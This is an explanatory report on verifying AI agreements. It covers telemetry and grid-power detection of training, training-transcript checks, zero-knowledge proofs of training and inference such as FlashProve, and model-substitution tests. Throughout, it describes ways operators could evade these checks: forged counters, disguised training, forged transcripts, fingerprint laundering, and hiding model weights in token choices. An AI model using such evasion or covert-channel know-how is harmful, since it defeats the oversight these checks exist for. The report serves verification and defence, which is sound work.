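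An operator under suspicion controls the machines that produce the telemetry. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that anyone with privileged access to the machine can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. The 98.2% figure doesn't apply in this case, because the operator can train a model while sending the verifier counter readings recorded during inference. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and make their results conditional on chip security features that protect the counters.

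| Study | Signal | A customer is cheating | The operator is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters, up to 8 GPUs | Results apply if the provider controls the counters | Results fail unless the hardware protects the counters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power probe, 1 GPU | Results apply | Results apply if the verifier can secure the probe |
| Kimpson | Power probe, 1 GPU | Results apply if the customer declares all its work | The verifier must also control the reference recordings |

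External probes are more robust, but somebody has to install and guard them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would need to be on site continuously. Putting a probe on every chip in a data centre would be a large project, and no study has tried it.

Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that remain useful when neither the computer nor the GPU can be trusted. A verifier sends the chip a computing task with an unpredictable input and times the answer. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. The timing can indicate that a chip is in use, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues describe the measurements as rough indicators rather than proof.

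Using several kinds of signal at once makes cheating harder. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its total power use with the figure reported by its GPU. The gap was 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts for several disguises, because they kept the computer's main processor busy, which the GPU counters didn't detect.

### From one server to a cluster

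Rahman and Tajdari found disguised training easier to detect on several GPUs than on one, because the chips have to exchange data in characteristic patterns. They detected at least 99.6% of it on several GPUs. But their largest machine was a single server with eight GPUs. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, and the links between servers work differently from those within one. Kimpson's results show that a classifier may work poorly on data from another experiment, even when both experiments use the same model of GPU. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers flagged all of Kimpson's prompt reading as training. Their other classifier made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed every window of one hidden training run.

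The regular cycle in a large training run's power use might be measurable from outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion. The measurements contained a cycle of about 2.5 seconds from AI training, which people first mistook for a grid stability problem.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as its speed changes. In simulations, two meter readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with 1% false alarms. Combining evidence from many windows lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for a whole day. Only one of eight disguises often hid training. The strongest form of that disguise hid training in 73% of the windows, but 87% of the runs still triggered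 an alarm within a day. It also increased the computation needed to train a small language model to the same quality by 93%.

No one has yet repeated this on a real cluster. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference and have not compared it with real recordings. The simulation assumes that power drops by about 30% in each pause. According to *EasyRider* (2026), big clusters may lose 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second, so the real signal could be stronger. Other repetitive work, including inference in large batches, can produce a similar rhythm.

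The signal can also disappear for innocent reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 GPUs, where training caused power swings that could endanger the grid. Meta's engineers wrote software that keeps the chips' power use steady during the pauses. It removed the pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3%. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could get around batteries that smooth the load by moving the meter closer to the chips, but that would not help here because the smoothing happens on the chips themselves. If grid operators come to require such measures, a meter at the building's entrance may be of little use for telling training from inference.

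Some modern training is also hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from their scores, so long periods of inference alternate with weight updates. None of the three chip studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. A classifier that labels the answer-generating phase as inference would be correct about each window in that phase but would miss that the customer was training a model.

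Identifying the type of work does not show how much was done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a trusted power meter could limit the amount of hidden computation. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use what it saves for something else. On A100 GPUs, the power reading could in the worst case be compatible with hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues tested hid at least 41%. Under the most favourable conditions they considered, including being able to rerun the declared work at the same chip settings, the limit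 fell to 5.9%.

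## How can a claim about a training run be checked?

A power meter may show that the chips in country B spent 100 days training something. The verifier in D has more specific questions about the developer's declaration:

- How much computation went into the model? The developer declared 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- What data did the developer use, and did it leave out the prohibited biological sequences?
- Which weights did the run start from? If the developer started from a model it had already trained, the declared total leaves out the earlier run.
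- Did the required tests take place, and did the developer test this model rather than a weaker one?

A verifier could answer all four questions from a training transcript, which is the record needed to repeat the run. It contains the data in the order it was used, the code and its settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Most large developers save checkpoints anyway. With the transcript, the verifier can calculate the FLOP, search the data for prohibited sequences, inspect the starting weights and repeat the tests on the final checkpoint. But the developer wrote the transcript, so the verifier first has to establish that it is genuine.

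### Shavit's scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a scheme that much later work builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind described in 2022.) The scheme works as follows.

1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every large training run.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their logs.
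4. For each fingerprint they find, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to matching weights.
5. The verifier picks random segments of the transcript, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and trains them again. A segment passes if the new result agrees with the recorded one.
6. The verifier checks whether the run in the transcript obeyed the rules.

Governments would also have to track chips through the supply chain, because inspectors can't read the log of a chip they don't know about.

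The fingerprints connect the transcript to physical chips. Without them, the developer could hand over a flawless transcript of some other run. The fingerprints can also reveal a run that the developer never declared. If a tenth of a provider's chips hold a fingerprint from such a run, inspectors who read the logs of 30 random chips have about a 96% chance of finding one. Both uses depend on the firmware, which the party under suspicion may be able to alter.

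### What the spot checks cost

As with records, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of detection if 1% of the segments are false, no matter how many segments there are. Dividing the run into more segments therefore makes the inspection less work overall, but the developer has to store more checkpoints.

The run in B took one million chip-days. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters at about 810 gigabytes. For a model of that size, 300 checks would cost:

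| Segments in the run | Chip-days to re-run one | Chip-days to re-run 300 | Share of the original run | Storage for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 30% | 0.8 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 3% | 8 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 81 petabytes |

The storage actually needed would be larger, because repeating a segment also requires the optimizer's state (the running averages that help determine each change to the weights).

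*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, shows how to avoid keeping everything. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the scientist combines the hashes of all that epoch's checkpoints in a Merkle tree, which produces a single short hash called the root. The scientist publishes the root so that anyone can later check an individual checkpoint against it. A random number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments will be checked, and the scientist deletes the others. A frontier developer could do this daily. In the last row of the table, it would then hold about 0.8 petabytes of weights at a time, plus the selected segments. However, an investigator with a new suspicion a year later couldn't go back to the deleted segments.

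The figure of 300 checks assumes that 1% of the segments are false. If a developer put all its prohibited data into ten of the 100,000 segments, 300 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding any of it. In a dataset of ten trillion words, ten segments hold a billion words, which is a large amount of text on a subject such as biology. If the developer spreads the same data thinly over the whole run, every segment differs slightly from what the developer claimed, and detection depends on how precisely the verifier can repeat the training.

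Repeated training rarely gives identical weights, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore allows some error. In the test that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, the error for segment *i* is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖).

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded weights at the start and end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result, and the double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the distance between Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ by how far the weights moved during the segment. If they moved by 10 units and the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. A strict limit on this error will fail some honest developers, but loosening it makes cheating easier.

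Faulty hardware also makes a training run harder to check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips would silently corrupt data 100 to 1,000 times in a run of ten million chip-hours, and a sophisticated cheater could make deliberate changes look like these faults.

### Forged transcripts

Checking a transcript by retraining began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wanted a model's real trainer to be able to show that it had done the training if a thief claimed the model. They argued that forging a transcript would take a thief as much work as training the model honestly.

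Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) disproved this by presenting forgeries that took significantly less work to produce than an honest proof. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reduced that work further, with methods that succeeded even when the verifier changed the settings of its checks. It concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

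The forger starts from the finished weights and works backwards. They might choose a supposedly random starting point that is already close to those weights, or slightly alter the training data so that each update moves the weights in the direction the forger wants. Retraining may not expose the fraud, because training on the altered data does lead from each checkpoint to the next.

Unlike a thief, a developer under an AI agreement did train the model, but would want to hide what it trained the model on. It may also be willing to use more computation on a forgery than the training took, which would make no sense for a thief. Choi and colleagues therefore defined a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which requires the verifier to reject a false dataset even if the prover uses as much computation as is feasible to forge the evidence.

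One proposed repair requires the developer to fix a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, before training begins. The starting weights and the order of the data must both follow from the seed, so a forger can no longer choose them to suit the finished model.

The other repair works because a model predicts data better for a short time after training on it. The verifier measures how well the model predicts a sample of the declared data at successive checkpoints, compared with text it was not trained on. If the transcript is true, predictions of the sample should improve sharply right after the segment in which the model supposedly trained on it. If too many examples show no such jump, the developer probably skipped them. Choi and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters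 than in one with 70 million. Their methods caught every attack then published against proof-of-learning, using as little as 1.3% of the original training compute.

The memory test has a serious gap because a developer can train on everything it declared and secretly add prohibited data, and the declared data will still produce the expected jumps. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the test doesn't reliably detect such additions. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the verifier could see the weights and the data and would keep them secret, and they didn't claim that their methods were provably robust.

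### Fingerprinting every update

Liu and Sharma's software records every change to the weights. Before and after each update, it multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers, and hashes the result. It also hashes the data and the optimizer's state. The weights' hash at the end of one update has to match their hash at the start of the next, so the developer can't swap in other weights between the two without being detected. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates during the run.

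The check has about a 1% chance of repeating any single false update, but about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of 300. In tests, the system almost always detected added, removed or substituted data when there was enough of it to affect the model meaningfully. Liu and Sharma also tried to change a trained model's behaviour without disturbing its fingerprint, but could not do so undetected.

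The largest model tested had two billion parameters and ran on two GPUs. Recording and checking made its training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. A 19% increase would add 19 days to a 100-day run, which would be a noticeable burden but much less than repeating the run.

But the recording software runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't extract the code of the deliberately obscured program at the software's core, or forge its behaviour. This assumption seems reasonable in machine learning research, for which they designed the system and where authors could attach certificates to their results. It is much harder to accept for a government that owns the machines and can assign a team of engineers to reverse-engineer the program.

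### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a computation as claimed, without revealing its secret inputs. The developer would commit to its data and weights, then prove that training on that data produced those weights. The verifier would not need the data or a cluster to repeat the training.

The obstacle to proving a claim about a training run is the amount of computation required. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, involves randomness, and carries state from one step to the next. Liu and Sharma report that *zkDL* (2023), which describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training, needed a little under a second per update for ten million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would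 multiply the computation needed for frontier training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a 100-day run on the same chips would take roughly 137,000 years.

Researchers have reduced the computation needed for proofs by having them cover less. In one common form of fine-tuning, the developer trains a small add-on to a finished model and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs for this kind of fine-tuning that fail if the developer uses a sample from outside the permitted data, skips an update or changes a setting. The proofs also tie the run to specific starting weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that another system took about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters.

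*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves, without following the training, that a committed language model reaches a stated value of its training objective on given texts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the computation needed for such a proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The proof would show D how well the model predicts text, but it wouldn't answer D's questions, because a model trained on prohibited data or with twice the declared compute could reach the same value.

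Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a proof of training compute. The developer commits in advance to the data, the starting weights and a secret description of one training step. During the run, the chips publish hashes of intermediate results, while a device on the cables hashes what the machines send each other. The auditor then picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and proves that the selected numbers are correct and agree with the hashes.

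Checking selected numbers instead of the whole calculation reduces the cost about 100,000-fold. If 1% of the numbers in a large matrix multiplication are wrong, 4,605 random checks will miss them all with a probability of only about one in 10²⁰. Each proof also carries a running total:

FLOP so far = FLOP up to the previous step + FLOP in this step.

If the total exceeds the limit the developer declared at the start, the proof fails. The developer could therefore prove that a run stayed under a legal threshold without revealing the model's design.

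Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to do their additions in a fixed order. Producing the proofs costs extra. Their figures imply that 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours to prove one whole training step of a 405-billion-parameter model, so an auditor would usually ask for proofs of smaller pieces.

Nobody has built the system, and in June 2026 its designers expected a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems. The one they call the greatest risk is that no one has yet proved the backward pass of even a million-parameter language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. The design also leaves out training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. For reinforcement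 learning, a proof would also have to cover the generated answers and their scores.

In April 2026, Ansari rated proofs of training as still needing research and development. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) tentatively favors re-execution on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

### Was it the only run?

Even if the transcript from B passes every check and the developer did train the declared model on the declared data, the developer could also have trained a second model on the same chips. It could have kept no transcript of that second run, or withheld the transcript from D.

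Compute accounting addresses this, and re-execution makes the accounting more reliable because the verifier measures for itself how long the declared work takes. If the verifier repeats 300 of the 100,000 segments and they take 7 chip-days each instead of 10, the declared run accounts for only 700,000 of the million chip-days in the provider's records. The remaining 300,000 would be enough for another run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may say that it spent them on experiments and failed attempts, but the verifier can then ask for transcripts of those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the goal as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

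A developer could declare deliberately slow code, train with a faster version that gives the same weights, and use the spare time for a secret model. When the verifier reran the slow code, the measured time would match the records. To catch this, the verifier has to work out how fast the work could run on those chips, as well as measure how fast the declared code runs.

Another approach is to make undeclared training impractical on chips declared for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the updates that chips must exchange in a large training run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) likewise relies on a property, compartmentalization, that inference naturally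 has and frontier training can't have. It proposes protocols for checking a data centre's workloads for this property without making developers reveal confidential information.

### Where to repeat the training

The weights belong to a firm in A, the chips are in B, and the verifier works for D. Somebody has to decide where the 300 segments will run.

B is the most convenient place for the check, since it has the right chips and the files may already be there. But if D distrusts B's government or the provider, it can't rely on machines there to report a mismatch. D can't rely on machines in A either, because A's government may want to protect a national champion. D would trust its own machines, but the developer would have to send its data, methods and weights to a foreign government. Sending even one segment could reveal too much, since a checkpoint from the last days of training is almost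 the finished model.

Shavit therefore proposes a neutral cluster, run by a third party or overseen jointly by the two sides. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" and say countries would have to start developing it early. The same system overview that prefers re-execution proposes repeating the work on several different trusted machines, so that one compromised machine could not determine the result.

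The cluster wouldn't have to be large, since 100 chips could do the 3,000 chip-days of checks in the table's least compute-intensive row in a month. But it should have the same type of chip as the data centre in B, because different types round and add numbers differently. For a provider with several generations of hardware, the cluster would need a matching set of each.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a shared cluster, because the developer would repeat the selected steps on its own chips and send D only the proof. But the strongest version of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design depends on a device that the auditor owns and installs on the cables in B, so B's government would still have to let the device in.

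## How can a verifier tell which model produced an output?

A verified transcript from B shows how the developer made its model, but not that the provider in C is serving that model. D's residents see only text, which might come from the model that passed the weapons test in A, a smaller one that costs less to run, or the tested model after extra training that removed its refusals.

Customers of commercial AI services already have trouble telling which model produced an output. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights with fewer bits, skipping some of the model's layers, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) adds the case of an attacker who tampers with the replies, and warns that even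 high-quality replies are not reliable evidence of which model wrote them. A government that wanted to keep an untested model in service could use the same tricks.

### Testing the replies

D's regulator can open an account with the service in C, send it prompts and compare the replies with those of the declared model. Even if the service runs that model, the replies won't match word for word. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the server usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The regulator therefore has to compare many replies statistically.

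Honest providers run the same model on different chips and software, which changes the replies slightly and complicates the comparison. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for this. The test uses a local copy of the declared model to score how likely that model was to write each reply, then examines the least likely replies. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services in the study. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test could detect it after a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents and took a few minutes of GPU time.

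D can't score replies this way if the developer keeps the model's weights secret. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that needs only the returned text. The method prompts the model to make random choices and estimates what share of requests went to another model. It relies on language models making these choices unevenly, in characteristic patterns. D could collect the reference answers while its experts were testing the model in A.

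Less frequent substitution is much harder to detect. In a test that compares averages, a substitution rate one-tenth as high takes about a hundred times as many requests to detect. If 400 requests are enough to detect a rate of 10%, a rate of 1% would take about 40,000.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't pick them out and send them to the right model. This is a drawback for D, because if C's provider retrained the model only to answer questions about pathogens, its replies about cooking and tax law could be almost unchanged, and it would probably pass a test made of ordinary prompts.

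### Why honest machines disagree

A verifier that has the model's weights can rerun a recorded request and compare the results. But two honest servers can give different replies to the same prompt, even if they use the same weights and random numbers.

The main cause is rounding, as it is when a verifier repeats training. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits in most formats, but a large model needs billions of additions for each token, and their order varies. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, trace the variation to the type of GPU, the version of Nvidia's software, the number of chips sharing the model, and whether a chip processes a text all at once or generates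 it token by token. Servers also process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order too, so a reply may depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

Usually these differences are too small to matter, but some models amplify them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores groups of weights, known as experts, and sends each token to the highest-scoring ones. When two scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference can send the token to another expert and change the result considerably. A rounding difference can also change which token the model chooses at the end of the calculation if two candidates are nearly tied. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a single changed token changes every later one.

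A verifier can either tolerate small differences between results or require arithmetic that always gives the same result. Tolerating differences lets the provider keep its normal software, but a dishonest provider could hide some cheating within the tolerance. Requiring identical results prevents this, but it means changing the model or slowing it down.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

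TOPLOC takes the tolerant approach. Just before a model calculates the probabilities for the next token, it produces a long list of numbers called the last hidden state. A different model, prompt or number format would produce different numbers, so the provider can keep them as evidence of what it ran. Storing them all would take 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, so TOPLOC reduces them to 258 bytes.

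1. While serving the request, the provider picks out the largest values in the hidden states and notes their positions. Rounding disturbs large values less than small ones.
2. The provider finds the polynomial that passes through these points. For any *k* points with different positions there is exactly one polynomial of degree *k* − 1 or less, so its coefficients are enough to recover the values. With two bytes for each coefficient and two for a number that scales down the positions, 258 bytes can hold 128 points.
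3. The verifier runs the prompt and the reply through its own copy of the model and finds the largest values in its own hidden states.
4. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values. The check fails if too many of them differ in their exponent, which sets a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

The verifier already has the reply, so it can process all its tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. This makes verification up to 100 times faster than the original inference.

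Ong and colleagues tested the method on thousands of replies from three models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b. It detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms, even when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. Even after 3,000 honest replies without a false alarm, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day for a service that sends a million replies daily. Ong and colleagues list 8-bit inference, compressed memory of earlier tokens, and sampling among the method's limitations and topics for future work.

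A serious weakness of fingerprinting is that it doesn't show which model chose the tokens. A provider could generate the reply with an undeclared model, then run the declared model over the finished text once and save the fingerprint. The fingerprint would be correct because the declared model did process those tokens. Song calls this laundering. To catch it, the verifier has to check both that the declared model processed the tokens and that it would have chosen them.

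Even a little extra training measurably changes a model's raw output. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that small Llama and Qwen models give to every possible next token. When the unchanged model was run again on a GPU, the differences added up to at most 10.9. They added up to at least 471 after one training step on a single example, and to at least 3,499 when the weights were stored with 8 bits.

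Pal and colleagues use this gap in a scheme where the user encrypts the prompt and hides three known tokens at random positions in it. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the right model on all of them. The scheme requires public weights and running the model on encrypted text, which is still slow. It also doesn't verify how tokens are sampled, since a provider can claim to have picked any token with a probability above zero.

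### Re-executing the choice of tokens

The verifier can close that gap by controlling the randomness. If the provider must use a random seed it didn't choose, such as one derived from a number the user sends with the prompt, then the seed and the model's probabilities together determine each token.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the server picks "yes" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If the seed produces 0.35, every honest server picks "yes". If it produces 0.598, a server whose rounding gives 59.7% instead of 60% picks "no". Honest servers disagree only when the random number falls in the gap between their probabilities. With a gap of 0.3 percentage points at every step, they would disagree about three times in a reply of 1,000 tokens, and a different model would disagree far more often.

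*DiFR* (2025) turns this into a hypothesis test. The provider fully specifies the weights, number format, sampling settings and seed. The verifier then runs each prompt and reply through the specified model and measures how far the recorded tokens depart from the expected ones. The null hypothesis is that harmless numerical noise explains all the discrepancies. Because the verifier follows the recorded reply at every step, an early disagreement doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens.

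The remaining leeway also matters to the developer in A, because someone who controls the server in C could use it to smuggle out the weights, encoding them in ordinary replies through the choice between plausible tokens. To limit this, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, worked out which variations an honest server can produce and developed two ways to estimate them, so that a verifier can treat any other token as suspect. They tested their detection method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

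Verification can slow the leak of a model's weights by limiting how many bits a server can hide in its output. For example, the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters come to about 6.5 trillion bits. A server that sends ten billion tokens a day and hides one bit in each could leak all the weights in 648 days. If verification limits it to a hundredth of a bit per token, the leak would take about 177 years.

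Re-execution requires someone to hold the weights, the users' prompts and suitable chips. When the weights are secret, D has the same difficulty as with the training transcript in B, and its own residents' conversations are now involved. One solution would be a neutral cluster. Another is to have two providers in different countries run the same requests. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for settling a disagreement between two such servers. In schemes of this kind, the servers compare their records at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. A calculation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds, after which a referee only has to check one step. This works only if at least one of the servers is honest and rounding differences are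 not mistaken for cheating.

### Zero-knowledge proofs with FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof lets D check a reply without seeing the weights or trusting a second server. These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. Solberg cites a 2024 system that needed almost fifteen minutes for one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta. The model has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

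1. **Commit.** The provider converts the model to a version that calculates with integers and publishes a commitment to its weights. For Maverick this takes about 39 minutes. One commitment can serve up to 688,127 batches of requests, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24, before the provider has to make a new one to keep the weights hidden.
2. **Serve.** The provider answers requests and keeps the text.
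3. **Prove.** Later, a GPU runs the saved text through the integer model in batches and produces a proof for each request. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the weights stream in from the computer's main memory, so a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of its own memory is enough.
4. **Verify.** The user or regulator checks the proof against the commitment, using an ordinary processor and no weights.

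On one H100, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 and about 17 with a single request at a time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check with 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds with one. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, only one other system had ever proved Maverick's output, and it took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

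Proving took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. The baseline was Maverick running on eight H100s in an 8-bit format, while the proofs used a 4-bit release of the weights. Song describes the baseline as the time the model takes to read the text in one pass. Generating text token by token takes longer, so the ratio may be lower for a real chat service.

The computing required depends mainly on how many replies D wants proved. Suppose C serves D's residents a billion tokens a day. At 110 tokens a second, proving all of them would occupy about 105 H100s and produce 18 terabytes of proofs every day. Proving a random sample of 300 requests each day would take one H100 about 47 minutes. Because FlashProve works on saved text, D can pick the sample after the provider has committed to its replies. If 1% of the replies came from another model and proofs always exposed the false replies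 they checked, the sample would catch the provider on about 95% of days.

FlashProve doesn't yet meet that last condition. Solberg notes that by default each proof checks only one token, the model's most probable next token after a window of at most 1,024 tokens. An undeclared model will often pick the same token. If it does so 70% of the time, a proof exposes a false reply only 30% of the time, and D needs about 1,000 proofs for the same chance of detection. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a provider that cuts a reply short can still produce a valid proof for the shortened reply.

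The integer model also differs from the 16-bit model that most providers would want to serve. The two models' most likely tokens differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If C served the 16-bit model honestly, D would find 68 to 94 mismatches in 1,000 single-token checks, compared with about three caused by the substitution in this example. For the check to be useful, C would have to serve the integer model itself.

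Proof software can also contain mistakes. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit. Those proofs cover the protocol, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match. FlashProve also includes a slow second verifier, written in the proof language Lean, which agreed with the fast verifier on every test proof. A government relying on FlashProve would still want its own experts to read the code.

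### Other proof systems

Several groups published competing systems in 2026. Their speeds come from different models and machines and don't give a ranking.

| System | Model in the test | Proving speed | Are the weights hidden? | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | Yes | One token per window by default |
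| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 | No | Every generated token, the random sampling and the end of the reply |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | Yes | Every generated token |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | One sampled proof in 450 seconds on a GPU | Intended, but part of the security argument is unfinished | A random sample of the computation |

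Sable comes closest to proving what a user received. Its proof fixes the sampling seed and the rule for ending a reply, and handles contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so Sable is suitable for models whose weights are already public. Sable's integer version of a model is also less accurate than the original. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. On two common tests of knowledge and mathematics, the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals.

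*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves whole replies. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds, and spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. But its two models are much smaller than Maverick, and nobody has shown how the method would perform on a frontier model. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) and *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divide inference into layers or standard operations that a prover can handle separately. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that in August the start-up Attestable announced a system that is also based on integer arithmetic and has a limit of 16,000 tokens.

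Song wants providers to keep their normal software. In FlashProve-Next, the server saves intermediate results as it runs, and the provider later proves that a random selection of them is correct to within the expected rounding error. This avoids the mismatch between the integer model and the one the provider serves. In tests on five models, Song's error limits wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million honest computations.

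With the default sampling settings, a provider can skip or replace just under half of the computation or tokens, respectively, and still pass every time. Lowering that limit from half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. The default may be enough to catch a provider that swaps models to save money, since a swap makes nearly all of the computation wrong. But a hostile provider that changes one dangerous sentence in a long reply would stay well under the limit.

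Anchuri and colleagues give up more certainty for more speed. In their protocol, the provider commits to all the intermediate results of an inference, then reveals a few along random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Several natural ways of faking the results failed in tests on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, but the tests don't prove that every method would fail. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the protocol for repeated audits and for providers that face a penalty when caught.

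### Which method suits which verifier

| Method | What the verifier needs | What the verifier learns | Cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | An account, plus the weights or reference replies | Ordinary replies | A few cents and GPU-minutes for API-TAIL | Can miss rare or small substitutions |
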